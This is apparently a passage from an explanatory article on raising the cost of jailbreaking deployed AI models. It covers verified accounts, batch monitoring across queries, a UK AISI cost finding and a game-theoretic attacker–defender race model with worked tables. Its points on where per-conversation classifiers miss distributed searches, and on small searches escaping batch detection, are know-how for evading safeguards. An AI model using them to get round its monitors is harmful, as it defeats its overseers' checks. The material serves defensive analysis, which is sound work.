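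Companies can also make accounts harder to replace. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, only to organisations it has verified. An attacker who loses a verified account needs another organisation that can pass the checks, not just another $20. Someone who steals an account avoids both the payment and the checks. In November 2026, Anthropic began letting organisations allow access only from approved network addresses, which limits where a thief can use a leaked key.

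### Looking for patterns across queries

The $330 that UK AISI reported for its 660,000 queries doesn't include the cost of replacement accounts, because the companies had exempted its test accounts from bans. UK AISI says that repeated flags on standard accounts would probably have led to bans, so an ordinary attacker would have paid more or had to find a less conspicuous method.

UK AISI's main advice is to monitor traffic in batches, combining information across conversations. A classifier that examines one conversation at a time can block each suspicious query without detecting that thousands of them belong to the same search. UK AISI thinks that better classifiers alone may not stop its method. It also advises companies to use several layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

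Monitoring can end a search as well as raise the price of each query. Suppose the company has a 10 percent chance of recognising a search in each batch of 10,000 queries, and can then block it across all the attacker's accounts. A search of 660,000 queries has only about a 0.1 percent chance of going unnoticed. If the chance of recognition per batch is 1 percent, about half of such searches go unnoticed. A search of 160 queries fits within one batch, so it would usually go unnoticed in either case.

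A stream of queries that repeatedly trips the biology classifier is much stronger evidence of an attacker than volume alone. Finding such patterns requires records. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5.2 for 30 days unless it expressly authorises an exception, and this retention may be a problem for customers with confidential material.

### A race to find the flaw

Companies can also look for flaws themselves and repair those that attackers find first. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe this as a race. In their Stackelberg model, the defender first commits to how much it will invest in discovery and repair, and the attacker sees this before deciding how hard to search.

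The attacker and the defender race to find a single flaw. If the defender finds it first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, they can use it until the defender repairs it. The next table defines the symbols and gives each an example value.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Units of search effort | chosen by the attacker |
| *r* | Rate at which one unit of effort finds the flaw | 0.1 per day |
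| *c*_A | Cost of one unit of effort | $100 |
| *v* | What the flaw is worth to the attacker while it works | $1,000 per day |
| *m* | Rate at which the defender finds the flaw first | 0.1 per day |
| *μ* | Rate at which the defender repairs a flaw in use | 0.1 per day |

A rate of 0.1 per day means an average wait of ten days. With *a* units of effort, the attacker finds the flaw at rate *ra* and wins the race with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). A win is worth *v*/*μ*, or $10,000 in the example, because the flaw works for ten days on average. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

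(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *c*_A × *a*.

The first bit of effort is the most valuable. It increases the chance of winning at a rate of *r*/*m* per unit, so it is worth *vr*/(*mμ*) per unit. If that is no more than *c*_A, the attacker doesn't search at all. The search therefore stops when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr*/*c*_A.

Below this threshold, the attacker chooses the most profitable effort and wins with probability

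1 − √(*mμ* / (*vr*/*c*_A)).

In the example, *mμ* is 0.01 and the threshold is 1, so the defender has reached 1 percent of the threshold. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, which gives the attacker a 90 percent chance of winning. The table shows the effect of changing one value. The last column averages over all races, counting those the defender wins as zero days.

| Change | Attacker's effort | Chance that the attacker wins | Average days the flaw is in use |
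|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 units | 90% | 9 |
| Search costs 4 times as much | 4 units | 80% | 8 |
| Search costs 25 times as much | 1 unit | 50% | 5 |
| Search costs 100 times as much | none | 0% | 0 |
| Defender finds flaws 4 times as fast | 16 units | 80% | 8 |
| Defender repairs flaws 4 times as fast | 4 units | 80% | 2 |

Quadrupling the cost of searching cuts the attacker's effort by more than half but lowers the chance of success only from 90 to 80 percent. The chance of success also falls to 80 percent if the defender either finds or repairs flaws four times as fast. Stopping the search would require raising its cost a hundredfold or both finding and repairing flaws ten times as fast.

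Of the three options, faster repair is the most useful because it also limits how long a successful attacker can use the flaw. Faster discovery leads attackers to increase their search effort from 9 to 16 units to keep up.

Query prices are only part of *c*_A, which also includes the attacker's time, computing power and replacement accounts. If queries make up a tenth of the total, quadrupling their price raises *c*_A by 30 percent and lowers the attacker's chance of winning from 90 to 89 percent. Query prices alone would have to rise about 990-fold to stop the search.

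These results come from a model, not measurements. Majumdar and Chavan call the values in their own experiments illustrative and did not fit them to data on real attacks. The exact percentages also depend on the assumption that both sides find flaws at random and at constant rates.

Another assumption matters more for AI queries. The attacker in the model pays for all the planned effort in advance, even if the race ends early, whereas real attackers can pay for queries one at a time. If they could also stop as soon as either side found the flaw, faster discovery by the defender would reduce their expected costs and expected winnings by the same proportion, so it could no longer make a profitable search unprofitable. Faster repair still could, because it reduces the value of a win.

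### When repair is worth paying for

Majumdar and Chavan also calculated how a defender should divide its spending. In one experiment, when attacks were cheapest, the best plan put all the extra money into faster repair. Compared with a plan that could improve only discovery, this plan reduced the average time in use by 62 percent and the defender's total cost, including expected losses, by 38 percent.

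Stopping every attack isn't always the defender's best choice, because it can cost more than the losses it prevents. But this calculation includes only the defender's own losses, and an AI company might bear only a small part of the harm from a jailbreak. It would then spend less on finding and repairing flaws than the public would want.

Repairs work faster when each one blocks more attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round of testing finds one at random, sometimes one that is already fixed. If each repair blocks only the attack that was found, blocking them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to 100 families of ten and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 520 rounds.

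Even then, the company may never finish repairing flaws. Letting a model read longer inputs or use new tools makes new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender can eventually block every individual attack and still have at least one open at any given time.

An update can also undo an earlier repair. They therefore recommend keeping a growing collection of past attacks and checking that each new version of a filter still blocks them. The tests should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass.
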